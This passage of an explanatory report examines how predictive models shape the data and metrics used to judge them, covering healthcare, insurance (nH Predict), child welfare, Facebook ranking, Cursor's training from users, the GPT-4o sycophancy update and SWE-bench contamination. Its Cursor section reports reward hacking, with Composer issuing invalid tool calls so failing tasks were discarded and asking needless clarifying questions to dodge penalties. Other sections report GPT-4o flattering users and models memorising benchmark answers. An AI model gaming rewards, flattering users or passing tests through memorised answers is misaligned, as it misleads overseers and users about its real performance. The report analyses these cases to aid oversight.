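Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this into a general form. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it helps to bring about:

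PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Finding one is hard because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Retraining avoids the difficulty by holding the data fixed. Each new version is the best fit to the data that the previous version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

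If this process reaches a model that retraining leaves unchanged, the model is performatively stable. It is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, but it isn't necessarily optimal, because a different model might have lower error on the data that its deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe a bank. There are two types of loan applicant, a riskier type with X = 1 and a safer type with X = −1. The bank predicts a probability of default of ½ + θX, and charges more interest when it predicts more risk. Higher interest makes default more likely, so the real probability is

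½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the difference that exists anyway and ε is the strength of the bank's influence. With squared error as the loss, the stable and optimal models are

stable: θ = μ / (1 − ε)

optimal: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the bank gave everyone the same score, 70% of the riskier applicants would default. A model trained on that experience predicts 70%, and the higher interest raises defaults to 74%. The next version predicts 74%, defaults rise to 74.8%, and the process converges on 75%. At that point the model's predictions are exactly right, and 5 in every 100 of the riskier applicants default because of how the bank set its prices. (Defaults among the safer applicants fall by the same amount, from 30% to 25%.)

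The optimal model predicts a default risk of about 83% for the riskier applicants, of whom about 77% default. It overstates the risk, but its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188. More extreme predictions push people closer to certain default or certain repayment, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the bank's prediction error, not to what is good for borrowers. The rehabilitation example is an extreme case. If an insurer uses a model that predicts 0 days for everyone and then pays for 0 days, the model never makes a recorded error, so it is both stable and performatively optimal.

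The framework allows a different loss, such as one that counts missed days of care. But somebody would have to measure how many days patients needed, and the insurer's records don't contain that.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one clear lowest point) and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together under somewhat different conditions on the loss. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that a stable model can in general be far from optimal, and develop ways to reduce performative risk directly. Stability is still a major goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several refinements of retraining, including penalties on large jumps between versions and methods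 that use the results of several earlier rounds.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues does not include the case in which nobody uses a model. The framework can compare one deployed model with another, but it can't define the effect of introducing the first one, which is what a patient, a borrower or someone deciding whether to use a model at all would want to know.

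### Accurate and harmful

Doctors make this problem harder to spot, because they give different treatments to patients with different predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it was helping.

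In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. The hospital treats everyone at first, and the model correctly learns survival rates of 70% and 50%. The hospital then treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%, so the fast-growing group goes untreated and its survival falls to 30%. The two groups' survival rates are now further apart and the model still ranks them correctly, so its AU-ROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which a hospital monitoring that metric would count as a success.

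It could notice the problem by checking calibration, for example whether half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% do survive. Only 30% of them do now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if every patient gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference for those whose treatment changed. Good calibration throughout is therefore a sign that the model has been useless for choosing treatments.

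But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain. The new version predicts 70% and 30%, which matches the latest data exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated. The hospital's cut-off is still 60%, so it treats the same patients as before. Retraining again changes nothing, which makes the model performatively stable. Its AU-ROC is also higher than it was at the start. One in five patients with a fast-growing tumour dies within six months because the hospital no longer gives them a treatment it used to give. The harm is not visible in the new data, which include no treated patients from that group.

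The opposite error is also possible. Suppose certain patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack, and a drug cuts it to 20%. Doctors prescribe the drug when the predicted risk is above 30%. The model correctly predicts 40%, the patients get the drug, and only 20% have heart attacks, so the prediction looks too high. If the hospital retrains the model on these data without accounting for the treatment, the new version predicts 20%. Doctors then stop prescribing the drug, and the risk returns to 40%. With further retraining, the prediction would keep alternating between 20% and 40%. Because of the 30% cut-off, a small change in the prediction can cause a large change in treatment, which violates one of the conditions for convergence.

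Whether a rise in the AU-ROC is good news depends on what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for hospitals that used to treat everyone or no one:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AU-ROC rises | If the AU-ROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
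| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

These results assume a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and a fixed cut-off. Real hospitals are more complicated, and few have treated everyone or no one. But in numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling predictions without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AU-ROC rose by more than 0.1. This is evidence that the problem doesn't require unusual conditions, but it doesn't show how common the problem is among deployed models.

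Real accuracy figures can be ambiguous in the same way. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The model may simply have failed, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that weak performance after deployment can also come from successful treatment, since patients who recover early no longer look like correct predictions. They recommend a trial that gives a random selection of clinicians access to the model and compares how patients fare. Liu and colleagues report a trial of this general kind in education, where a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points over six years. By contrast, an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts suggested little or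 no effect on students' success.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In child welfare, the agency's own decision can be the label. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, call workers decide whether to have it investigated. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, built for the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh, gives them a score for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. The workers want to know whether the child is in danger, but placement also depends on whether anyone investigates, what the investigators think of the family, and whether a court agrees.

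All of the problems described above could therefore arise. If nobody investigates a report, the child is unlikely to enter care, whatever is happening at home. If a high score makes staff more likely to investigate and to take a family's problems seriously, it can help bring about the placement it predicted. If the agency retrains the model on those placements, families like the ones it already investigates most will tend to get high scores again.

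The developers' defence uses evidence from outside the agency. Coston and colleagues recount that the developers tested whether the score also identified children with a heightened risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. It did, and the developers concluded that placement was "a reasonable proxy for child harm". Child welfare staff don't decide which children go to hospital with injuries, so this second proxy doesn't share the label's main weakness.

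Critics can accept that result and still object to the label. Guerdan and colleagues cite research in which social workers who investigate such allegations raised concerns about predictive models. A model may not receive what a caller said on the phone, for instance. Injuries are also just one form of harm, and a neglected child may never need hospital treatment.

An overall link between scores and injuries also doesn't show that the same score corresponds to the same risk for all families. Suppose 1% of low-scoring children later suffer a serious injury, compared with 2% of high-scoring children from poor families and 4% of high-scoring children from richer ones. The score would predict injury in both groups, but high-scoring children from poor families would be half as likely to be injured as those from richer families. To check for this, an analyst would have to compare injury rates across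 groups of families with the same score.

Such a comparison is most informative about the label if the hospital records date from before anyone used the score. If staff act on high scores and their help prevents injuries, the link between the score and later injuries will weaken because the tool is working.

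## What happened at an insurer that reportedly set staff targets from an algorithm's predictions?

The stroke patient whose insurer stopped paying on day 17 is fictional, but reporters and plaintiffs describe something similar at naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for several private American insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company's prediction tool, nH Predict, for the health news outlet STAT. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles.

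The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Because the payment is fixed, an insurer keeps more of it when patients leave sooner. Leaving sooner isn't always bad for patients. Ross and Herman report that nursing homes had for decades made large profits by keeping people as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care.

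### What nH Predict predicts

A naviHealth employee enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The tool finds similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients and produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. The report also estimates the patient's progress, the amount of therapy and the risk of a return to hospital, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing. The company says the tool uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation, and that naviHealth uses it only for those facilities.

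naviHealth's tool is meant to estimate how long a patient needs skilled care, but its database records how long earlier patients received it. A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the database consists of providers' reports on the type and length of care and on how patients fared. Those stays may have been too long if a nursing home profited from an extra week, or too short if an insurer stopped paying. An average is also a poor estimate for the sickest patients. The tool allotted 20 days to a woman whom a stroke had paralysed on one side, though severely impaired stroke patients stay almost twice as long on average. naviHealth could not point the reporters to any peer-reviewed study that compared its predicted discharge dates with patients' outcomes.

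### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022, naviHealth told its case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) gives both figures, citing internal documents that STAT obtained. Former employees told STAT that they could be fired for missing the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

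One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across patients. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, a summary of the STAT series, calls it an overall target. Suppose a case manager has 30 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, 510 days in total. Her patients could stay about 15 extra days between them under a 3% margin, but only about 5 under a 1% margin. With the 1% margin, one patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would put her over the limit unless someone else left early.

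Since 2023, the company has consistently said that the tool is a guide that helps families and providers plan, and that it does not decide coverage. In the 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group supports this with a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president. Druga says that about 1,500 care coordinators (whom STAT calls case managers) review continuing stays and can approve more days. Only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse them, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. She adds that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, but ultimately decide the schedule using their clinical judgement.

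Much of this is compatible with STAT's account. Even if a physician signs every denial, the predicted date can determine when a coordinator gathers the records and whether she asks for more time. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the projected day. Several former employees found the tool useful for understanding patients and objected only to how managers used it.

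There is less evidence about the physicians themselves. In 2019 a naviHealth medical director asserted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer met Medicare's criteria, citing her predicted stay of 16.6 days. A federal judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth. In 2021, employees complained that physicians were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and a supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trains its physicians to read the whole file. These incidents conflict with the company's description of its process, but they don't show how often physicians followed the prediction.

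### Length of stay in three roles

If STAT's documents are accurate, naviHealth judged its staff by the gap between actual and predicted stays. Length of stay was then part of both the prediction and the performance target. The public evidence is stronger for some of its roles than for others:

| Role | What sources document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | STAT obtained documents with targets of 3% and then 1% for the gap | The targets shortened stays |
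| Label | Predictions draw on the recorded care of earlier patients | Stays that ended early because of the targets entered the database and lowered later predictions |
| Oversight signal | Former employees say managers disciplined staff over the gap | Executives, client insurers or regulators took a small gap as proof that the tool was accurate or the care adequate |

If naviHealth retrained nH Predict using stays that its own targets had cut short as labels, each version could have predicted shorter stays than the last, as in the rehabilitation example. No published evidence shows whether this happened. Even without retraining, the 1% target would tend to make the predictions look accurate by pushing actual stays towards them.

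### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. It covers prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care before it begins. For care after a hospital stay, UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, when naviHealth began doing prior authorisation work for it.

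One episode in the report resembles the case of the benefits office's rising find rate. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model for automating authorisations, and both the speed of reviews and the number of denials rose. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials rose because the model found evidence against requests that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but a model that wrongly rejected sound requests would also have raised the denial rate. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

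The subcommittee does not attribute the overall rise to nH Predict, and UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation in the same years. The subcommittee's staff call the figures troubling whether predictive technology or human discretion caused them. A presentation from January 2022 shows a care coordinator using nH Predict to find the "optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. Druga confirms in her declaration that staff used to run an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-facility care to a physician. She says they stopped in May 2023, and UnitedHealth Group maintains that physicians never relied on those reports to deny care.

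### The lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle in a fall. UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of therapy, after which his family spent around $150,000 on his care before he died. Other patients and families have since joined the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, and want to represent everyone the company denied benefits because of nH Predict.

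In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise it made in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding whether the predictions were accurate or the patients needed more care.

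In the dispute over documents that followed, UnitedHealth offered its criteria for evaluating medical directors but objected to producing those for care coordinators, arguing that coordinators' metrics could not show how physicians decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, rejected that argument. The company must produce records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators. It must also produce documents on the tool's design and goals, and on any review of the tool by the company's AI Review Board. The court did not require the tool's data, rules or source code, so the case may never reveal whether data from later stays went into the model, unless the design documents mention it.

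The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. In May, Elkins (2026) set a timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* under which the case would be ready for trial in about December 2027. In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). No court has yet decided what part nH Predict played in any denial.

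### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The plaintiffs' complaint alleges that when patients appeal denials based on nH Predict's predictions, more than 90% of those denials are reversed. News reports about the case often describe this figure as the tool's error rate. An error rate would have to compare the number of days nH Predict predicted with the number patients needed, and the complaint's figure includes neither.

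The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that means 2 in every 1,000 patients who receive a denial, the 90% figure describes only those 2.

### What the inspector general counted

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reported a much higher appeal rate in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. In June 2024, 19 insurers together denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves, and other contractors denied 9% of theirs. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials.

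The 19 insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026), so the sample is broad. But the figures are about admission to a facility, while the 1% target was about how long patients stayed. The figures also do not measure nH Predict's accuracy, and if naviHealth stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, as Druga swears, it had no part in the denials of June 2024.

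A companion report on other kinds of care gives reason not to blame the tool for every high denial rate. naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for either. Insurers also reversed a far smaller share of these denials on appeal. The American Hospital Association puts the shares across all plans at 36% and 43%, respectively.

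### What appeals can prove

The inspector general concludes from the 95% that insurers initially denied some patients care they needed, and expresses concern about the denials that nobody appealed. It does not claim that 95% of all denials were wrong. Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18. Insurers reversed about 17 (0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171) and upheld about 1. Nobody tested the other 82. If none of those would have been reversed on appeal, the share for all denials is 17%. If every one would have been, it is 99%. With a for the share of denials that patients appeal and r for the share of appeals that succeed, the share p that would be reversed if everyone appealed lies in the range

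ar ≤ p ≤ ar + (1 − a)

The width of this range is 1 − a, or 82 percentage points here, and it doesn't depend on how many appeals succeed. The lawsuit's figures are 2 appeals per 1,000 denials, with 90% of those appeals successful. They give a range of 0.18% to 99.98%, which provides almost no information about denials in general.

Any narrower estimate needs an assumption about why people don't appeal. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the denials that nobody appealed are sounder than those that were appealed. If half of the 82 would have been reversed, for example, the overall share would be 58%. But many people may not appeal because they are too ill or don't know how, and their cases could be just as strong. A hospice executive told STAT that the process can last two and a half years, longer than some of his patients live. An independent review of randomly chosen denials,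 including those that nobody appealed, would provide an estimate that doesn't depend on why people appeal.

The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect label for whether the denial was right. Dolores Millam, whose case Ross and Herman describe, was recovering from surgery on a broken leg when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, a few days after the date the algorithm had predicted. The insurer and then an outside reviewer rejected her appeals. A judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full, but a count that ended with the outside reviewer's decision would have recorded the denial as correct. Gary Bent, who had had brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. The morning after he came home he could not recognise his wife, and he spent three weeks in hospital with meningitis. His illness doesn't prove that the last denial broke Medicare's rules, but a record of two wins and one loss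 would leave it out.

Successful appeals give an auditor a minimum rate of faulty denials, which was 17% in June 2024, and the individual files can show what went wrong. The success rate of appeals is much less useful for oversight, especially if an insurer can predict it. In December 2022, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer with perfect predictions could immediately approve the 17 of every 100 cases it would otherwise lose on appeal. Those 17 patients would be better off, and the success rate of appeals would fall from 95% to zero, but the 82 patients who never appeal would still be denied.

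## What has happened to such metrics at software companies and AI developers?

Most of what the public knows about naviHealth's targets comes from leaked documents, former employees and a lawsuit. Some software companies and AI developers, by contrast, have published their own accounts of metrics that misled them. They chose what to disclose, but they explain which signals went into training and why the usual checks missed the problem. Their metrics also change faster than an insurer's, because a user's click can become training data within hours, while a nursing home stay takes weeks to become a data point.

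### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In an early example, Facebook announced in January 2018 that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later leaked internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. The documents showed that Facebook assigned points to each interaction: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

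The points were the objective of the ranking system. Users' past likes, comments and reshares were the labels, because the system ranked posts by predicting how each user would respond. Managers also tracked the total to see whether the new feed was working.

But the total counted hostile comments the same as friendly ones. Before other adjustments, 20 furious comments earned a post 600 points, while 100 likes from relatives earned it 100. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was helping angry and sensational posts to spread, and European political parties told the company that they had begun to post more negative material because it now reached more people. The Washington Post later reported that Facebook cut the value of the angry emoji in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

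### Accepted suggestions in a code editor

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that the feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company tries to keep the accept rate high because wrong suggestions break programmers' concentration.

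A high accept rate depends partly on knowing when to show nothing, since even a perfect model sometimes could not know what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently used a separate filter for this. A small model scored each situation on 11 features, and Copilot stayed silent if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change the suggestion model itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

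0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the responses for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept 38.4% of the new model's 79 suggestions over the same work, which is again about 30. So they would get about as much help as before, with 49 unwanted suggestions instead of 70. That is a benefit, but a reader who saw only the 28% could think the model had become much better at predicting edits. The accept rate would also rise if the model stuck to easy edits, such as closing a bracket,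 and left the difficult ones to the programmer.

Engineers use the same key press to train the model and to check whether they are reaching their goal, and the announcement cites it as evidence of improvement. The key press shows that a suggestion looked right to the programmer at that moment, but not whether the code worked or whether the programmer deleted it ten minutes later.

Cursor's measures for Composer, its coding agent, cover a longer period. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments, which imitate the computer well but not the user, so Cursor wanted to learn from real users. It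 tests each new version before release and also compares versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. In one A/B test, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a key press because the user has had time to run the code. But surviving edits and complaints are both user responses, as are the data used to compute the reward. A user who doesn't notice a security flaw will keep the edit and won't complain, so neither the reward nor the A/B test would detect the flaw.

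### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn more reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one case, Composer had to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the example was discarded and it received no negative reward.

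Suppose Composer would fail 40 of 100 tasks. If it makes a broken call on 30 of those 40, the 30 tasks drop out of the training data, and the recorded success rate is 60 of 70, or 86%, instead of 60%. The discarded examples lack labels, like the benefits office's unchecked claims, but here the model's own output determined which examples were discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

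In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if the engineers had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

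Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real users, but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. In both of their examples the reward did not capture that, and they say monitoring revealed the problem with the clarifying questions. Users are good at catching failures they can see, but any single user may find an unnecessary question annoying but reasonable, and the pattern is obvious only to someone who can see the edit rate for all users.

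The problem remains when automatic tests replace users. For its later Composer 2.5 model, Cursor created training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from working software. Composer had to rebuild the feature, and the software's existing tests determined the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks at scale can also lead to unexpected reward hacking.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

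On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

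OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

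A signal can change which answer training favors without any change in what it measures. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training will produce more flattery.

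OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI published no figures on how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are a likely but unproven cause of the problem.

Thumbs ratings were also part of the evidence for releasing the update. OpenAI's A/B tests compare versions by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage. These tests seemed to show that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. One would expect this result if training had taught the model to please them, and a test that counts approval cannot reveal that a model has become sycophantic. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, also looked good in general, but none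 of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff who try each new version of the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the vague impressions of a few experts against good evaluations and satisfied users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

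The expert testers' judgement did not depend on thumbs ratings, so it could reveal a fault that the ratings shared with the reward. Their reports were a reason to look at more conversations before choosing between the experts and the numbers. There was still some reason to choose the numbers, since expert impressions can be wrong and a company that held back every release because someone disliked its tone would release very little.

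OpenAI changed its release rules in response. Its safety evaluations could already block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

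### How SWE-bench Verified stopped measuring progress

Developers also judge their models by public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports and requests in 12 public Python projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

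Developers routinely reported their scores on the benchmark when they released a model, which made it an objective as well as an oversight signal. OpenAI also tracked coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Nobody intended the benchmark's answers to be training data, but they were on the public internet, where developers collect text and code for training.

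Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, to have serious flaws:

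| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix could still fail. Another task came from a repair of three separate bugs, and its tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

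The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 found hard. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be flawed, and a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score 83.6%. The best score was already within three points of that. The audit could also have missed tests so lenient that they accepted bad solutions, because o3 would probably have passed them every time, which would have kept those tasks out of the 138.

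OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could only have memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one task from a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both a problem and its repair from the task's identification number alone.

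These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI goes further and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. The flawed tests make this plausible, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the function name that the task doesn't mention. Suppose one model solves all 418 of the other tasks and none of the 82 flawed ones, for a score of 83.6%. A second model that is worse at programming solves only 410 of the 418, but has memorized the answers to 20 flawed tasks. It would score 86%, so the benchmark could rank models in the wrong order near the top of the scale.

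OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified and competes with the other developers whose models it tested. Its evidence is more credible because the company also tested its own model and criticised its own earlier work. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### A replacement with the same fault

That recommendation lasted less than five months. SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and in February OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised answers in it. No model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. But this evidence did not show that the tests were fair. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the quality of the tasks.

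An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. In one OpenAI review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

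In this audit, the engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Lenient tests inflate scores and overly strict ones lower them, so scores could be too high or too low overall.

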